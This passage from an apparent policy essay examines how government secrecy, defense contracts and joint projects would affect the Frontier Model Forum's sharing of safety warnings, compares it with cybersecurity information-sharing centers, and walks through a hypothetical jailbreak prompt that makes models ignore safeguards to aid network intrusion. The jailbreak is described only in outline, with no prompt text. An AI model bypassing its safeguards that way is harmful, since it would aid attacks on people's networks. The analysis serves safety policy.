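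The act could solve the Forum's antitrust problem. Under section 708, companies that cooperate through a voluntary agreement with a government sponsor gain a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 so that manufacturers and distributors could coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI labs might use one to plan a joint pause or to compare safety tests before release. But they would have to accept government supervision of their meetings, and officials could decline to sponsor an agreement whose aims they disliked.

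### A project that takes in only some labs

The strongest case short of a merger is a government project that a few labs join while remaining companies. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is a loose example. It is meant to build an AI platform for scientific research on the department's computers and data. Within a month, the department had announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of them gave up its own models, so the labs still have as much information to share with one another as before.

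A secret project to build a military model would be more disruptive. If OpenAI and Google joined it, each would have some staff inside and some outside, with rules about what the two groups could discuss. The companies would still compete in the ordinary market and belong to the Forum, but their most experienced people might be doing work they couldn't mention there. With a partial merger, it is at least clear who has left the industry, whereas here the same company would be both a Forum member and part of the state's program.

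The effects of each kind of control on the Forum's main functions are mostly inferences, since few of these measures have gone far enough to test:

| Form of control | Information sharing | Agreed practice | Research funding | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Little change unless the tests are classified | Government methods may become the norm | Little change | CAISI gains better evidence for its drafts |
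| Secret thresholds and clearances | Members with clearances must withhold some findings | Briefs can't give the government's threshold | Most grantees can't see the main benchmark | Public standards may contradict secret ones |
| Defense contracts | Contract terms may restrict what suppliers say | Members avoid military uses | Military money favors cleared researchers | Contracts set private rules for each supplier |
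| Shareholdings | Little change | The government gains from early release | Dividends could pay for research | The rule-maker also owns shares |
| Control of computing power | Labs may hide failures that could cost them chips | Officials can make advice binding | Researchers need chips as well as grants | Conditions on chips work as standards |
| Joint project with some labs | Participants stop sharing their newest findings | Two sets of practice develop | The project funds its own research | Outsiders draft without the newest models |

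### How the government would come between members

The Forum's own account of how warnings should travel helps explain why secrecy would do so much damage. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, separates three activities that people often confuse:

- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange in which developers, researchers and governments all contribute and all learn. It is usually voluntary, and it works only if participants trust one another.
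- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Information flows one way, usually because a law or agreement requires it.
- **Incident response** is the urgent work of containing a particular incident and repairing the damage. The affected developer normally leads it, with outside help if necessary.

The brief recommends keeping information sharing between members separate from legally required reporting, because companies would have a reason to share less if telling other members about a problem also triggered a duty to report it. This matters most for near misses, which may be too minor for a formal report but can give early warning of something worse. The Forum also allows recipients to use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models.

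Classification would replace much of this sharing with reports to the government, and officials would decide who else could know what a lab had found. The other labs might eventually receive a warning, but they couldn't ask questions of the engineers who discovered the problem, who can often explain it best.

The government can classify only some of the dangerous things a lab discovers. The executive order that governs most classified information covers only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone else produced for it. What a company learns from its own tests on its own model would usually fall outside the order. The results of a classified test by CAISI or the NSA could fall within it. A separate law can make information about the design of nuclear weapons secret no matter who produces it.

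If four of the Forum's six members had clearances, eight of the 15 possible pairs of members would consist of a cleared company and an uncleared one. Even two cleared companies would need the responsible agency's approval to exchange classified findings. People who know a secret also become careful about discussing related public information, because an unguarded remark or a sudden silence could reveal the secret. Lawyers might well tell cleared staff to avoid entire subjects at Forum meetings.

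The NSA would also have mixed motives for passing warnings on. It protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and a jailbreak that works on an American model may work on a Chinese one. The government has faced the same conflict over ordinary software flaws, and in 2017 it published its process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. The rules favor disclosure but allow exceptions. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a jailbreak.

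Officials can sometimes use secret knowledge to help labs without revealing it. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration described a filter they had developed together to tell dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could safely release, and Anthropic used them to build the filter. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Forum so that other developers could copy it. This worked because the agency planned from the start to produce something the company could use. Officials would have no such plan for a flaw that a secret test found unexpectedly.

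### What the cybersecurity centers do differently

American companies and government agencies have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks for more than 25 years through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). President Clinton called for such centers in 1998, and banks opened one of the first the following year. Electricity companies, hospitals and businesses in many other industries now have their own. If a bank notices a new form of attack, it can send the details to its center, which removes the bank's name if asked and warns the other banks.

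Most of this material is sensitive but not classified. Senders mark it with one of four labels. Red limits it to its direct recipients. Amber allows sharing with people who need the information in the recipient's organization and sometimes among its clients. Green allows sharing with the wider community, and clear permits publication. The sender chooses the label, so a company can restrict its own warning without waiting for official approval.

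Some employees of private companies hold government clearances and receive classified briefings. They often can't repeat what they hear to the engineers who would have to act on it. Agencies therefore try to write unclassified versions of warnings that leave out the source but keep the technical details companies need to protect themselves.

The electricity industry has dealt with the Forum's worry about reporting. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation runs the industry's center, but it also enforces reliability standards and can penalize companies that break them. It keeps the center's staff separate from its enforcement staff so that a utility can ask for help without inviting a fine. Congress took a similar approach in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which restricted the government's use of shared threat information to regulate the companies that provided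 it.

An AI forum could copy most of these rules, but it would struggle to keep its members anonymous. A report about an unnamed bank reveals little when there are thousands of members, but with only six AI developers, a few details about a model's behavior might identify its maker. A bank reporting an attack is also usually describing someone else's malicious software, whereas an AI lab often has to describe a fault in its own main product.

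Government help can also end. The center for state and local governments lost its federal funding in 2025 and began charging its members. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. The June 2026 order instead directed the Treasury, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The White House describes the clearinghouse's job as coordinating the search for software flaws, checking them and distributing patches. That would help companies deal with flaws that AI finds in other people's software, but the order doesn't give the clearinghouse the Forum's task of exchanging warnings about flaws in the AI models themselves.

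### One flaw under three arrangements

To see how much the arrangement matters, suppose that on a Monday someone discovers a short prompt that makes Lab A's newest model ignore its safeguards and help break into computer networks. The prompt exploits a weakness in a training method that all six Forum members use, so it probably works on their models too. Nobody has used it in an attack yet. The dates below are guesses, but the rules determine the order in which people learn of the prompt.

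Under today's arrangement, Lab A's own safety team makes the discovery, then spends two days confirming it and having a lawyer check the description for trade secrets. On Wednesday evening Lab A sends the prompt through the Forum's secure channel, and on Thursday the other five labs test their models and start work on a fix. Lab A may tell CAISI but probably doesn't have to, since nobody has been harmed. Developers outside the Forum learn nothing until somebody publishes the prompt or attacks one of their models with it. Because sharing is voluntary, Lab A could also fix its own model and keep quiet.

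**Some members cleared.** Labs A, B, C and D have clearances, but E and F don't. This time government evaluators find the prompt during a classified test at Lab A. A few cleared employees learn of it immediately and can start on a fix, but they aren't allowed to explain it to most of their own safety team. The agency spends a week considering whether the prompt would be useful against foreign models, then tells B, C and D. After three weeks it gives E and F an unclassified warning to check their safeguards against a general type of attack. The warning doesn't contain the prompt, so E and F may test for the wrong thing.

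Suppose the six labs have merged into one program with a duty to report. The team that finds the prompt tells the program's safety office on Monday, and on Tuesday every team with a similar model is working on the same fix. Private developers learn of the problem only if the program approves a warning. If the warning is delayed by three weeks, a company about to publish open weights could release a vulnerable model that it can't recall.

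| Who learns | Today | Some members cleared | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of Lab A's safety team | Monday | Perhaps never | Monday |
| Labs B, C and D | Thursday | The following week | Tuesday, inside the program |
| Labs E and F | Thursday | After three weeks, in outline | Tuesday, inside the program |
| The government | When Lab A decides to tell it | Monday | Monday |
| Developers outside the Forum | When somebody publishes or uses the prompt | After three weeks, in outline, if at all | When the program approves a warning |

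Labs E and F do worst when only some members have clearances. They still pay their fees and attend the meetings, but for three weeks an attacker who found the same prompt could use it against their models. The government is better off than it is today, because it learns about the prompt on Monday without relying on Lab A's goodwill.

How soon the other labs learn of the prompt depends largely on who found it. If Lab A had discovered it alone, a day before the government's test, it could probably have told all five other members that week, even under the second arrangement. Labs would therefore have a reason to test their models thoroughly before letting the government in. Officials could also shorten the delay considerably by writing an unclassified version that included the prompt as soon as they confirmed the flaw. They would be least willing to do that when they wanted to keep using the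 prompt.
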